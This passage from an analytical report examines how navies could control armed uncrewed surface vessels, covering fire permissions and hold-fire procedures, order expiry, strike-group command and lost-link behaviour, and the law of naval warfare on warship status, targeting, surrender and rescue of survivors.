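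With ten attack boats, the officer would have less than 10 seconds for each, and the ammunition limit would be reached after three. The captain could allow the officer to approve a whole group, which the American directive permits for a semi-autonomous weapon. The approval should cover only the craft already on the display, so that a fishing boat the attackers overtake isn't treated as part of the group and targeted.

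A friendly helicopter whose IFF transponder has failed is safe from the USV, because the order excludes aircraft, but it may be less safe from the frigate. If the USV reports an unknown aircraft that doesn't answer IFF queries, the frigate's crew may take the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility. The report should therefore include when the USV's equipment last received a correct reply from an aircraft known to be friendly. If it has received none all morning, the lack of a reply is very weak evidence of hostility, and the crew should consult the flight schedule.

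After a drone attack, the captain might want to add low, slow aircraft to the permitted targets, but a returning helicopter could look much like a drone on radar. The captain could permit fire on such aircraft only while every friendly helicopter is on deck, and have the permission lapse automatically before one takes off.

### Stopping the fire

American air-defence crews have traditionally distinguished between "cease fire" and "hold fire". "Cease fire" means to stop launching but let missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, and means to also try to stop those missiles from reaching their targets. The order for the USV uses "hold fire" because whoever calls it may have just recognised a friendly or civilian vessel.

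Anyone in the formation may call "hold fire" by voice without giving a reason. The sailor at the USV's console presses the stop control before asking why, unlike the carrier staff who let minutes pass after Gettysburg fired. The boat then cuts the firing circuit, as the Aegis key does, and sends an acknowledgement. Only the tactical action officer may restore the circuit, after finding out why the hold was called.

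The stop message might not get through, so the frigate sends the boat a "permission continues" message every second, and the gun locks if none arrives for five seconds. At 10 rounds a second, the gun could finish both aimed bursts within those five seconds. The lock would protect the next contact but probably not the first, so the shot limit is an important part of the cease-fire procedure.

An enemy might imitate the call to disarm the boat. A false voice call would interrupt firing only until the officer had checked it, and the boat would accept only coded messages from the frigate. Brutzman and colleagues suggest recording orders in a blockchain, a shared log that is hard to alter, so that participants can detect missing or forged messages. For one ship and one boat, numbered messages with digital signatures should be enough.

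The console must also show whether the gun is live, because the American directive requires feedback on a weapon's status. The crew should practise stopping the gun as often as firing it.

### When orders go stale

A detailed order can be wrong an hour after the captain signs it because a ceasefire has begun, a helicopter has taken off early or a camera has failed. Devitt mentions the 1982 battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

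Expiry times are a better safeguard than cancellation. To cancel an order, somebody has to notice that it is out of date and get a message to the boat, whereas an order with an expiry time lapses even if everybody is busy or the radio fails. If circumstances change at a random moment and nobody notices until the order is due for renewal, a four-hour order will be out of date for two hours on average, and a half-hour order for 15 minutes.

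An officer who makes seven renewals in a morning can easily start doing it out of habit, though. The officer should have to answer specific questions each time, such as which friendly aircraft are in the air and whether the identification equipment is working. On Gettysburg, answering those two questions might have revealed much of the danger before the jets returned.

The safe default when permission lapses depends on who would die if the weapon did not fire. For the USV, the safe default is to hold fire, since at worst the navy loses a boat and the frigate loses one layer of its defence. On a ship under missile attack, holding fire could kill the crew, so a captain might reasonably leave Phalanx in automatic mode when other permissions expire.

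### When the enemy learns the rules

An enemy can probe an uncrewed vessel without risking many lives. Scharre warns that an adversary who finds a weakness in an autonomous system can exploit it until a human notices and changes the system or how people use it. In the strait, attackers who discovered the 25-knot threshold could come in at 24 knots among the fishing boats and speed up at the last moment. They could also jam the radio, which would lock the gun.

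The captain can vary the thresholds from day to day within limits that the crew has tested, and renewals are a natural time to do it. Officers should also review every contact that came close to meeting the criteria, because a series of them may be a rehearsal. These measures don't solve the jamming problem, so the frigate has to keep enough of its own guns ready to manage without the USV. A navy that can't do this shouldn't rely on the boat as a screen.

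An enemy may also want the boat to fire, as in the hospital-ship scenario. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree makes it harder to trick the boat into firing, and the officer who looks at the picture can ask why a contact seems to be inviting attack. Some rules should still be public. Fishermen need to know that they should slow down or turn away when a warship signals to them, and attackers would learn little from that advice that they couldn't learn from the warnings themselves.

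### When consent is only nominal

When the boat is already alongside and the convoy leaves at dawn, a captain may get only a short briefing before signing an order for software that other people wrote. That captain is closer to the Patriot crews of 2003 than to an Aegis captain whose own sailors spent months preparing the doctrine. Devitt argues that commanders who are given only part of the relevant information, to serve somebody's agenda, haven't made a free decision. Expiry times can't fix this, because they don't help the captain understand the order.

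A navy could test the captain's understanding before accepting the signature. The boat could spend several days in the strait with its gun disabled, as Aegis ships do with new doctrine. The captain would then look at 20 of the contacts the boat met and predict how it would have treated each one. A captain who got several wrong would need more time with the system or a simpler order. The officers who renew the permission should take the same test.

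The captain must also be able to refuse. If refusing means that the convoy sails without an escort, the captain's signature is weak evidence of consent. A fleet could record how often captains reject or amend the orders that come with a new vessel. If none ever do, the fleet should suspect that they are signing without much thought.

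## Who commands uncrewed vessels, and what happens when the link fails?

Anyone who gives an order to an armed uncrewed boat assumes that somebody has the authority to change it and a working link to send the change. In an American strike group, which consists of an aircraft carrier and its escorts, neither is certain. The Navy has a long-established way of dividing command among the group's officers, but it has not decided where uncrewed vessels belong in it.

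### Command by negation

A rear admiral normally commands the strike group and divides the fighting among several warfare commanders. A cruiser's captain usually runs air and missile defence. The commodore of the destroyer squadron deals with enemy ships and submarines, the head of the carrier's air wing plans strikes, and another officer handles information warfare, including jamming and deception.

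These officers work under "command by negation". Each acts within the admiral's general orders, reports what they are about to do, and goes ahead unless the admiral overrules them. For example, an air defence commander who wants a destroyer 20 miles further north announces the move and makes it, without losing time waiting for permission.

The admiral's silence signals consent only while the radio works, because the admiral cannot object if the link fails. An officer who hears nothing for an hour on a busy circuit will probably suspect a fault and try another way to get through, but software needs an explicit rule for telling consent from a broken link.

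### Why uncrewed vessels fit badly

A destroyer serves several warfare commanders at once, because one needs its radar and another its sonar. If one wants the ship beside the carrier and another wants it 40 km away, the captain can tell them the ship can't do both and refer the dispute to the admiral. An uncrewed vessel may carry the same mix of sensors, but it has no captain aboard to raise the conflict.

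A remote operator with enough standing in the group could speak for the vessel, but the officers who run the Navy's USV units are fairly junior. Lieutenants took command of three USV divisions in January 2026 (Alfaro, 2026, *Commanders of Unmanned Surface Vessel Divisions 31,32,33 Assume Command*). Warfare commanders are usually captains, three grades higher.

The Navy assigns underwater vehicles to the submarine force, surface vessels to the surface force and flying drones to naval aviation. In DefenseScoop's *Navy exploring options to solve its ‘unmanned dilemma’* (2026), Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the service, said that this arrangement suits maintenance, but that one kind of system is seldom enough for a whole mission. He called this his "unmanned dilemma". For instance, a commander searching a strait for mines might have to draw on all three parts of the Navy for an underwater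 vehicle to inspect the seabed, a surface vessel to relay its signals and a drone to watch for attackers.

Naval leaders have known about the gap since at least December 2019, when the head of Fleet Forces Command ordered the surface force to write a concept of operations for large and medium uncrewed vessels (Defense News, *Fleet Commander Directs U.S. Navy’s Surface Force to Develop Concepts*, 2020). More than six years later, Galdorisi wrote in *The Navy-After-Next* (2026) that no such concept had emerged, even in the most basic form. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security thought the Navy probably did have some concepts, and unpublished drafts would explain the disagreement. The Navy's shipbuilding plan has 39 medium USVs in fiscal 2027 and 83 in 2031, so the question will soon affect far more than a few prototypes.

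### Who could hold control

Operators can control an uncrewed vessel from a nearby ship or a centre ashore, and most such vessels are remotely operated rather than fully autonomous, according to Lawfare.

An operator on a nearby host ship sees much the same picture as its crew and can question the tactical action officer directly. The carrier Theodore Roosevelt already has a control centre of this kind for the MQ-25A, an uncrewed refuelling aircraft (Defense News' *USS Theodore Roosevelt becomes first carrier with built-in unmanned air warfare center* (2026)). The main weakness is range, because a direct radio link has roughly the same horizon as radar. An antenna 30 metres up on the ship can reach one 10 metres up on the uncrewed vessel out to about 36 km. A relay on a helicopter at 300 metres could reach the vessel from about 84 km. Beyond that, the ship generally needs a satellite or a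 chain of relays.

A shore centre would survive an attack on the strike group, and its specialists could work in shifts and follow one vessel for months. But they would depend on long-distance links and might know little about what the group was doing. USS Gettysburg's watch team misunderstood the carrier's flight schedule while sailing in the same group, and a team thousands of miles away would have to work harder to stay informed.

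Caudle's own idea is to have a commander for robotic and autonomous systems within the strike group, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Mulls New Robotic And Autonomous Warfighter Role*. This officer would know how to combine uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines to get the result the admiral wants. Caudle compared the post to "a joint task force commander just for these systems alone". He told DefenseScoop in February that the idea was only about two weeks old.

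Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, sees some value in having an advocate for these systems. But he said in Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* that it might be best to leave them with the existing communities, so that every community learns to use the technology. A separate commander would add coordination and risk.

Martin's objection is strongest in combat. Each existing warfare commander is responsible for a type of threat or task, while the robotics commander would be responsible for a type of equipment. If a submarine appeared near an uncrewed vessel, the commodore and the robotics commander would both have a claim to direct the vessel. Strike groups already use coordinators who allot aircraft among the warfare commanders without directing the fighting. A robotics coordinator could do the same for uncrewed vessels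 and explain what each one can't do. The group would still have to specify who controls each vessel at any moment and who can stop it.

### Seahawk with the Roosevelt group

The Navy's current test is Seahawk, the 42-metre vessel that sailed with the Roosevelt. It moved from prototype to the operational fleet on 14 April 2026. OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026) reports that a USV squadron and a Navy research centre operated it before then. Imagery the Navy released in September shows the destroyer USS Chafee practising how to refuel it under way.

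Yeni Şafak's *USS Theodore Roosevelt brings US carriers in Middle East to three* reports that the deployment began on 27 September. The Maritime Executive reports that the carrier left San Diego on 8 October, but most accounts agree on September. The carrier reached the Middle East in mid-November. While the group was crossing the South China Sea, Interfax-Ukraine listed the uncrewed vessel Seahawk as part of it, tasked with electronic reconnaissance, surveillance and early warning. A Navy count of American ships in the Arabian Sea, published in KPBS's *San Diego-based carrier arrives in the Middle East* (2026), includes no uncrewed vessel, though the Navy may not have counted Seahawk as a ship.

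It is not publicly known who controls Seahawk. Its maker, Leidos (2026), describes it as working within the group's command-and-control framework, which could fit any of the arrangements above. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) is the clearest public evidence that the host ship controls it. Citing a Leidos release, it reports that the Roosevelt's personnel operated Seahawk during an exercise near Hawaii. But the release of 8 September names Sea Hunter as the only vessel of its class at that exercise, so the claim may result from confusing Seahawk with its sister vessel.

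Martin told Breaking Defense that the Navy would want to know how reliable the link is and whether the vessel works best close in or over the horizon. Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer at the Hudson Institute, pointed out that Seahawk is slower than the carrier and might be left behind. Falling behind could also break the link. If the carrier makes 30 knots and the vessel an illustrative 20, the gap grows by 18.5 km an hour, and a direct link with a range of 36 km would break after about two hours. The group would then have to slow down, post a relay or let the vessel travel alone.

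The Navy did not answer Breaking Defense's questions about what it wanted to test. Martin thought the Navy was probably not ready to fire weapons from Seahawk, although it might study how the vessel could carry them. If the Navy fires no weapons from the vessel, the deployment can show who positions it and how often the link fails, but not how the group would handle weapons release.

### Delegated Autonomy Levels

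Caudle issued his Fighting Instructions on 9 February 2026, according to Military Times' *Sailors need to see themselves in ‘fabric’ of new warfighting instructions* (2026). They set out the Delegated Autonomy Levels, which limit what a unit may do without asking higher command and range from conditional execution to full tactical autonomy. The names suggest that a unit at the lowest level acts only when set conditions are met, while one at the highest decides for itself how to carry out its orders.

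Each mission area has its own level, so a ship could have wide freedom to hunt mines and very little to attack other ships. The level depends on the proficiency the unit has shown, the tactical situation and the acceptable risk. The U.S. Navy's *C-NOte #4* (2026), which Caudle sent to the fleet in January, ties the level to "demonstrated situational competency".

For crewed ships this is a sensible refinement of command by negation, because trust no longer has to be all or nothing. Under this system, an admiral could have given Gettysburg a low level for air defence until its crew had practised more with the carrier.

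The three conditions are harder to apply to an uncrewed vessel. Its proficiency is specific to one version of the software working with particular sensors, so an update may make earlier results unreliable. Crews change too, but a captain can usually tell when a new team is struggling.

The tactical situation may also change after a commander sets the vessel's level of autonomy. Once the link is down, nobody can lower that level, so the vessel keeps all the freedom it was given when its commander knows least about what it is doing. A human captain who loses contact can choose to be more cautious than the level requires, but software will do so only if its designers or its orders provide for it.

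Commanders will reasonably accept more danger to a vessel without a crew, but removing the crew does not reduce the danger to a nearby fishing boat. Commanders should judge the risk to the vessel and the risk to other people separately, because a single figure for acceptable risk would hide the difference.

The public text of the instructions leaves open whether a level includes authority to release weapons. This matters less aboard a crewed ship, where the rules of engagement and the captain's written delegations already cover weapons release. For an uncrewed vessel, full tactical autonomy could mean freedom to choose a course and switch sensors on and off, or freedom to choose and attack targets. The latter would make the vessel's armament an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive, which normally requires senior approval for such weapons. An admiral could not avoid that requirement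 by raising a level. The Navy could remove most of the doubt by stating that no level includes weapons release on an uncrewed vessel unless a separate order grants it.

Caudle has instructed the Navy to fix "doctrinal shortfalls, organizational seams and process gaps" in how it uses robotic systems, DefenseScoop reported. In October he still considered the concepts for deploying uncrewed forces too fragile to make the fleet fully hybrid (Defense Daily's *CNO Downplays Near Term Unmanned Hybrid Fleet*).

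### Acting on the last known intent

Under the instructions, units with higher levels of autonomy keep following the commander's last known intent when communications fail. This intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. It lets subordinates adapt when the plan no longer fits.

Suppose the intent is to keep a strait free of mines, and a captain whose radio has failed sees a boat lifting a mine out of the water. The captain may guess that a ceasefire has begun and that the boat is clearing mines, and hold fire. An uncrewed vessel programmed to stop boats that handle mines would detect a boat and a mine, and might attack. *USS George Washington Heading Home After Combat Deployment To The Middle East* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) reports that on 29 November American forces destroyed an Iranian uncrewed surface vessel that was trying to lay mines in the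 Strait of Hormuz, so vessels programmed this way could well meet minelayers.

Naval officers may struggle to express intent clearly even to each other. Virgadamo (2019) argued in *Doctrinal Shortfalls in Navy Mission Command* that the Navy lacks a standard vocabulary for tactical tasks, which makes orders longer and less precise. The imprecision, unlike the length, is a problem for a computer. Naval doctrine also relies on its readers to fill gaps. The U.S. Navy's *Fleet Warfare* (2021) describes itself as authoritative but not prescriptive, and says that applying it requires judgement. Somebody has to exercise that judgement for an uncrewed vessel before it leaves, and write down the result.

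Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School want uncrewed systems to follow their commander's intent throughout a deployment, however long or distant. That is a good aim, but the commander may change their mind during that time. Each statement of intent should therefore expire, as permission to fire does, after a period that depends on what the vessel might do. A vessel mapping the seabed could safely work for weeks on old instructions, while one that intercepts boats might need new ones every few minutes.

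### Return, loiter, hold fire or continue

Lost-link behaviour is what an uncrewed vessel is programmed to do when it can no longer reach its operators. There are four basic choices.

| Behaviour | Where it fits best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Vessels carrying valuable sensors or data | It leaves a gap in the group's defences, and an enemy may follow it to the carrier |
| Loiter | Short interruptions in open water | A slow or stationary vessel is easy to capture and can obstruct shipping |
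| Hold fire | Armed vessels in a skirmish | It cannot defend itself or the ship it protects |
| Continue | Surveillance, supply runs and attacks on fixed targets in open war | Nobody can recall it if circumstances change |

Holding fire concerns the weapons, while the other three concern the vessel's movement, so an armed vessel needs one instruction for its weapons and another for its movement. For example, it could continue its patrol with its gun locked.

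Returning to the carrier is hard because it keeps moving. At 25 knots it can be 93 km from its last reported position after two hours. The vessel's orders should give a rendezvous time and place, far enough from the carrier that a pursuer would learn little about the carrier's position. The vessel must also be able to navigate without satellites, as Seahawk did in testing, because an enemy who jams the radio will often jam satellite navigation too. In the Pacific, home may be too far away. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that Caudle raised the difficulty of crossing 5,000 nautical miles of that ocean when he discussed Ukraine's uncrewed systems. At 12 knots the trip would take more than 17 days.

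Loitering gives operators time to restore the link, but can also give an enemy time to seize the vessel, as Iranian boats tried to do with the Saildrone. A vessel that has lost its engine or navigation can't follow any of these instructions. This may have happened when Russian jamming left a Ukrainian boat drifting towards Romania.

When an unarmed vessel loses its link, continuing the mission is often the best choice. Caudle told reporters that carrying food and spare parts was a major use for USVs, and a supply vessel that finishes its run without a link is unlikely to hurt anyone if it avoids collisions. An explosive boat heading for a pier without a link is much more dangerous, and nobody could call it back if a ceasefire began during its last hour at sea.

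An enemy who knows how an uncrewed vessel behaves when its link fails can trigger that behaviour by jamming. Jamming would open a gap in the defences if the vessel is set to return, or disarm it if it is set to hold fire. If it is set to continue its mission, an enemy who wants an incident could cut the link and then send a fishing boat across its path. In a skirmish, holding fire is normally the least bad of the three options, provided the crewed ships can defend themselves without the vessel.

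Most interruptions are probably short, so the vessel should react in stages. For example, its orders could have the gun lock after five seconds while the vessel keeps its course and tries its other communications paths. After 10 minutes it would leave any shipping lane and loiter, and after an hour it would head for the rendezvous. At 15 knots it would travel 4.6 km in the first 10 minutes, so planners would have to be sure it could do so safely from anywhere in its area.

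### When the controlling ship is lost

An uncrewed vessel's software can't determine from silence alone whether the controlling ship is being jammed or has sunk. Strike groups prepare for the loss of a warfare commander by naming an alternate. Similarly, an uncrewed vessel needs a list of alternate controlling ships stored in its software, and each ship on the list needs the codes that make the vessel accept its orders.

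In an ordinary handover, the new controller requests control of the vessel, the old one releases it, and the vessel confirms the change to both. If the controlling ship sinks, it can't release the vessel, so the vessel has to accept control from the next ship on its list after a set period of silence. If that period is too short, two crews may both believe they are in control, because the first ship was only jammed. If it is too long, the vessel spends part of the battle without supervision.

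Splitting the transfer would reduce both risks. The alternate ship could take over steering after a few minutes, but any permission to fire would lapse. An officer on that ship would have to look at the vessel's sensor picture and approve targets again. If the first ship reconnected, it would have to request control instead of resuming it automatically.

Losing a control ship can also overload its alternate. If a ship that controls four boats sinks, an alternate that already controls four will have eight, perhaps twice as many as one person can supervise, and probably during an attack. The alternate therefore needs to know beforehand which boats to send to the rendezvous. A shore centre would be a useful second alternate for steering, because whatever sank the first ship may also have damaged the other ships.

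Common standards help ships of different navies take over control of uncrewed vessels from one another. NATO's best-known control standard, STANAG 4586, was written for uncrewed aircraft and defines five levels of access. At the first level, a control station receives an aircraft's data through another station, and at the second it receives the data directly. The third level adds payload control, the fourth adds flight control, and the fifth adds launch and recovery. STANAG 4817 is meant to extend common control to other uncrewed systems, including vessels.

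The older standard treats payload control as a lower level of access than flight control, which makes sense for a camera. On an armed boat, control of the weapon should require a higher level of access than steering, because an allied ship could reasonably steer the boat to safety without having any right to fire its gun. A technical standard also can't settle who has authority. Two frigates that exchange messages without trouble may still have different rules of engagement, so their navies have to agree before they sail what each may do with the other's vessels.

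### What Autonomous Warfare Command would change

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would change how the American military buys uncrewed systems and prepares people to use them more than it would change who commands them in combat. The approved mission, as quoted by Vincent, is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed capabilities. Project Agincourt, the team designing the command, plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

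The President can create the command under existing law, according to the National Law Review, but the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants for it may require legislation. The version in the Senate committee's draft bill would have less power over purchasing. In the meantime, the individual services are likely to keep control of most of the budget and purchasing.

Dedicated careers in robotics could eventually give strike groups more senior operators, who would be closer in rank to a warfare commander than a lieutenant is. A central buyer could also require every vessel to accept orders from the same control equipment. But if the command sent its own operators to sea, they might answer to a headquarters ashore as well as to the admiral. The admiral would need sole authority over them before the group sailed.

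Detailed procedures are more likely to come from a new Navy centre in Virginia whose job includes writing doctrine and tactics for robotic systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Launches Robotic, Autonomous Systems Warfighting Center*, the centre will work alongside the existing communities without replacing them. Martin recommended a similar arrangement. Seahawk's deployment should give the centre a record of how often the link failed and what the vessel did each time. The centre could start by writing rules for lost links and handovers.

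## What does the law of naval warfare require of a ship without a crew?

Who commands an uncrewed vessel also affects its legal status, because the international definition of a warship depends on its commander and crew. In an armed conflict at sea, only warships have belligerent rights, which include attacking the enemy, searching and capturing merchant ships, and enforcing a blockade. Most of the treaties behind these rules date from before 1950, and their drafters assumed that a warship had people aboard.

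### Is it a warship?

Under Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry the marks of its nationality, be commanded by a commissioned officer whose name is on the service list, and be "manned by a crew" under military discipline.

Supporters of remote command point out that the article doesn't say where the commander and crew have to be, a point Stamper (2021) makes in *Life, Liberty, and Property*, published in the US Navy's law journal. The definition's history also supports their view. It goes back to a 1907 treaty that built on the prohibition of privateers, private ships that governments had licensed to plunder enemy trade. The aim was to keep the people who fought at sea under state control, and a disciplined crew in a control room ashore is under state control. Britain's Ministry of Defence took this view in evidence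 to the House of Lords in 2021, according to Marine Technology News. CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* adds, drawing on American, Dutch, French and NATO doctrine, that a commander doesn't have to make every decision.

Opponents of warship status for uncrewed vessels rely mainly on the word "manned". *From technology to law*, a legal study of sea drones, accepts that an uncrewed craft can be a ship and that an officer ashore can command it. But it takes "manned" to require people physically aboard, so a vessel could be a warship if it carried only its gunners, but not if it carried no one. RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, argues that a sea drone may not even be a ship, because Article 94 of the convention requires ships to have crews. Schmitt and Goddard's *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) also considers warship status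 unlikely, but does not conclude that this bars navies from using such systems.

The argument from purpose is persuasive for a vessel that a known team watches and steers, but weaker for one that chooses its own targets without supervision. *From technology to law* concludes that an unsupervised vessel of this kind has no commander, because software can't hold a commission. A navy could reply that the officer who sent it out remains in command, as an admiral does over a distant ship. But the distant ship also has a captain aboard, while an uncrewed vessel that loses its link has no person controlling it.

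Governments have not settled how to classify uncrewed vessels. The US Commander's Handbook, the Navy's legal guide for officers, allows remote command and remote crewing. It lets an uncrewed vessel carry the prefix USS if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew operates it "by remote or other means". The Newport Manual, a 2025 expert text, also states that warships may be remotely operated or autonomous, but it classes the explosive boats of the Russia–Ukraine war as weapons. Australia calls its remote and autonomous systems "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Ukraine usually calls its boats drones or weapons and doesn't appear to have registered them as ships. *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026) reported that Britain was still working out how to classify its uncrewed vessels in September 2026.

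### What follows when it fires

*From technology to law* treats "warship" and "weapon" as the two possible categories for an armed sea drone and sets out what each would mean.

| | As a warship | As a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the enemy | It has the right to attack | The state that uses it has the right |
| Capturing merchant ships | Lawful, but hard without anyone to go aboard and inspect the cargo | It has no right of its own to do this |
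| Crossing foreign territorial waters in peacetime | Innocent passage | No right of passage |
| Immunity from seizure and search | Yes | Not because of its status, though government property may have it |
| If another state attacks it in peacetime | May count as an armed attack, which allows self-defence | May be unlawful without allowing self-defence |

The Newport Manual sensibly distinguishes reusable vessels from explosive boats, although, as *From technology to law* objects, the wording of Article 29 gives no basis for the distinction. A boat that destroys itself on impact works much like a torpedo, which doesn't need a captain. The status of whoever launches the boat matters more than the boat's own. A "mother ship" released the boats that attacked the corvette Merkury at Benghazi in November 2026. If it was a merchant ship, lawyers could question its right to launch an attack, regardless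 of the boats' status.

If a navy treats an armed USV as a warship and a court later disagrees, an enemy frigate that the USV had fired on would still have been a lawful target. The owner of a merchant ship that the USV had stopped would have a stronger complaint, because the owner could argue that the USV had no right to give the ship orders. A navy can strengthen its claim that the USV is a warship by naming the vessel's commanding officer in writing and having sailors control its weapons. Contractors alone could not satisfy Article 29, because they are not under military discipline.

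### Choosing among contacts

Three rules of targeting apply whatever the vessel's status. Distinction requires an attacker to attack only military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require an attacker to take feasible steps to verify the target and reduce civilian harm.

Suppose an armed USV is monitoring a strait in wartime and detects an enemy frigate, a ferry passing behind it, a tanker and a fishing boat. The frigate is the easy case, because it doesn't have to be threatening anyone to be a lawful target. Once an attacker has positively identified an enemy warship, it may attack the ship without warning, according to a 2026 expert discussion in Just Security, an online law journal.

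Proportionality applies because of the ferry, since the attacker must consider civilians within reach of the weapon's effects. Software could estimate the danger to the ferry from its distance and the size of the warhead. The attacker must weigh that danger against the value of sinking this frigate now, which is much harder to automate because it depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. Often the simplest precaution is to wait. At 20 knots the ferry will be 3 km further on in five minutes, and the operator can attack then if the frigate is still there.

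A tanker is normally a civilian ship, but its cargo and destination can make it a target, and a camera can't see either. Boserup's legal blog post *Ukraine Asks the IMO to Treat Russia's Tankers as Warships* separates two kinds of Russian tanker. One taking fuel to forces in occupied Crimea is a military objective because it contributes directly to military action, while one exporting crude oil to Asia only earns money for the war. The United States is the main supporter of treating such "war-sustaining" ships as targets, but the San Remo Manual, a 1994 guide to naval law, rejected the idea. In June 2026 Ukraine told the International Maritime Organization that ships earning Russia this revenue could not be regarded as purely commercial. An uncrewed boat's software can't resolve that dispute, so people have to decide before the boat leaves which tankers it may attack.

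Small coastal fishing boats are exempt from attack and capture as long as they take no direct part in hostilities. Global IHL Initiative's *Naval warfare* (2026), guidance from talks led by Egypt, Indonesia and the Red Cross, also calls for reliable intelligence and authorisation procedures to verify targets, in defence as well as attack. The law sets no minimum probability for identification, but a commander who knew that only 44% of a classifier's alarms were right, as in the earlier example of a strait with 50 contacts, could hardly claim that an alarm alone was enough to identify a target. If the vessel has a working camera and there is time, having a person check the image is a feasible precaution.

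### A lawful target in the wrong place

The attackers at Benghazi may have broken the law even though the ship they chose was a military objective. Two Libyan soldiers died of injuries from the attack. Stefan Talmon explains in *Even the “Good Guys” Do Not Always Get Everything Right* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that a state at war may attack enemy warships far from the main fighting, but not in a neutral state's territorial waters. Libya was neutral, and the 1907 convention that contains this rule binds both Russia and Ukraine. Schmitt and McLaughlin reach the same conclusion in *Sinking a Warship in a Neutral Port* (2026).

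Ukraine replied that its right of self-defence isn't limited to the territory where Russia's aggression takes place. Some lawyers also doubt that neutrality law applies in the usual way when one side is an unlawful aggressor. Talmon acknowledges that debate but thinks the attack broke the rule. Libya had let the Merkury take on fuel and supplies, which a neutral state may do. It would have breached its own duties if it had let a warring state use a port as a base for naval operations.

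A geographic limit on firing is easier to program than proportionality. If a vessel's navigation is accurate, software can block it from firing inside a neutral state's territorial sea, which usually extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. Planners still have to supply the correct boundaries, and jamming of satellite navigation could cause the vessel to cross one by mistake.

The American strike on Bandar Abbas in July 2026 raised no such problem because it hit a naval facility in an enemy port. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes US Central Command's statement that the strikes reduced Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping, which is the kind of military advantage the law requires. Judging proportionality would also require an estimate of how many civilians were in or near the building, which the command's announcement did not give.

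### Accepting a surrender

An attacker has no duty to invite an enemy warship to surrender. The question arose after an American submarine torpedoed the Iranian frigate IRIS Dena off Sri Lanka in March 2026. The submarine reportedly warned the frigate's crew twice to abandon ship, but lawyers writing in Just Security concluded that it could lawfully have attacked without making any demand first.

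An attacker must stop once a crew has clearly surrendered, but an uncrewed boat may have trouble detecting the surrender. Suppose a patrol boat's crew raise a white flag when an explosive boat is 500 metres away. At 35 knots, the explosive boat arrives in 28 seconds. A remote pilot with good video could turn it away in that time. Software that detects only hulls and weapons would continue the attack. If the link to a remote pilot failed in the last minute, the pilot would not see the flag.

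The boat couldn't take prisoners either. Fiveson (2020) argues in *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* that uncrewed weapons weaken the usual reason for killing enemies instead of capturing them, which is that capture endangers one's own people. The moral argument is reasonable, but present law does not generally require an attacker to try capture first, and a crewed ship would still have to collect the prisoners. A navy should at least make sure that its boats can break off an attack and that an operator watches for signs of surrender during the approach.

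### Searching for survivors

The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to take all possible measures after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. This duty falls on the state and its forces, so a navy can't escape it by using a boat that is unable to help. What is possible depends on the circumstances. Parker (2026) explains in *US sank an Iranian warship and didn't rescue survivors* that a submarine that would be in danger on the surface may instead report where the survivors are. In that case, Sri Lanka's navy rescued 32 of the crew of the frigate Dena and recovered 87 bodies.

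A small uncrewed boat can sometimes rescue people, as a Corsair did when it picked up two helicopter crew off Oman in June 2026. But a 24-foot craft couldn't have taken aboard the Dena's 32 survivors, and an explosive boat is destroyed when it hits its target. The submarine practice is therefore the obvious model. Before the attack, the commander could choose which ship or coastal rescue service to alert, and could keep a drone overhead to find people in the water. If the attacker can safely send a crewed ship, a radio message alone may not satisfy the requirement to take "all possible measures".

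Jamming can also defeat this plan. IMRF, an international federation of rescue organisations, warns that electronic interference and attacks on rescue centres threaten search and rescue in wartime. The federation is contributing to an update of the San Remo Manual.

Fiveson worries that navies could avoid the duty to rescue survivors by building fleets without room for them. The convention's wording partly answers this concern, because "all possible measures" includes those that other ships and aircraft could take. But as a navy replaces more of its crewed ships with uncrewed ones, it can do less to rescue survivors, and the burden shifts to merchant crews and coastal states.

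Merchant ships have additional protection under the 1936 London Protocol. An attacker may not sink or disable one without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop (Kraska, 2026, *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law*). Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the weather is good enough, and land or another vessel close enough, to keep the people in them safe. An uncrewed boat working alone usually can't provide a place of safety, so a navy that wants to sink a captured merchant ship needs a crewed vessel nearby.

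### When the boat becomes a hazard

Older rules for mines and torpedoes suggest that an uncrewed vessel should become harmless if its operators lose control of it. A 1907 convention requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour of leaving its operator's control, and a torpedo to become harmless if it misses. *From technology to law* proposes similar rules for uncrewed boats, with a one-hour limit after operators lose control or oversight. No treaty yet requires this, so the paper presents it as what the law should be.

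For explosive boats, the proposal is good but too lenient. In an hour at 35 knots, a boat can travel 65 km and reach a busy port, while a drifting mine stays much closer to where it started. The rule is meant to prevent incidents like the sea drone explosion in Constanța in June 2026. A boat could disarm its warhead within minutes of losing contact and transmit its position so that ships can avoid it. A commander who wants the boat to complete an attack after losing contact would have to accept the danger openly and justify it.

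### Self-defence outside war

In peacetime or during a ceasefire, a ship may fire only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. The American standing rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or designated people and property. Force used to impede the forces' mission also counts. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force. Under these rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate", which gives commanders considerable discretion.

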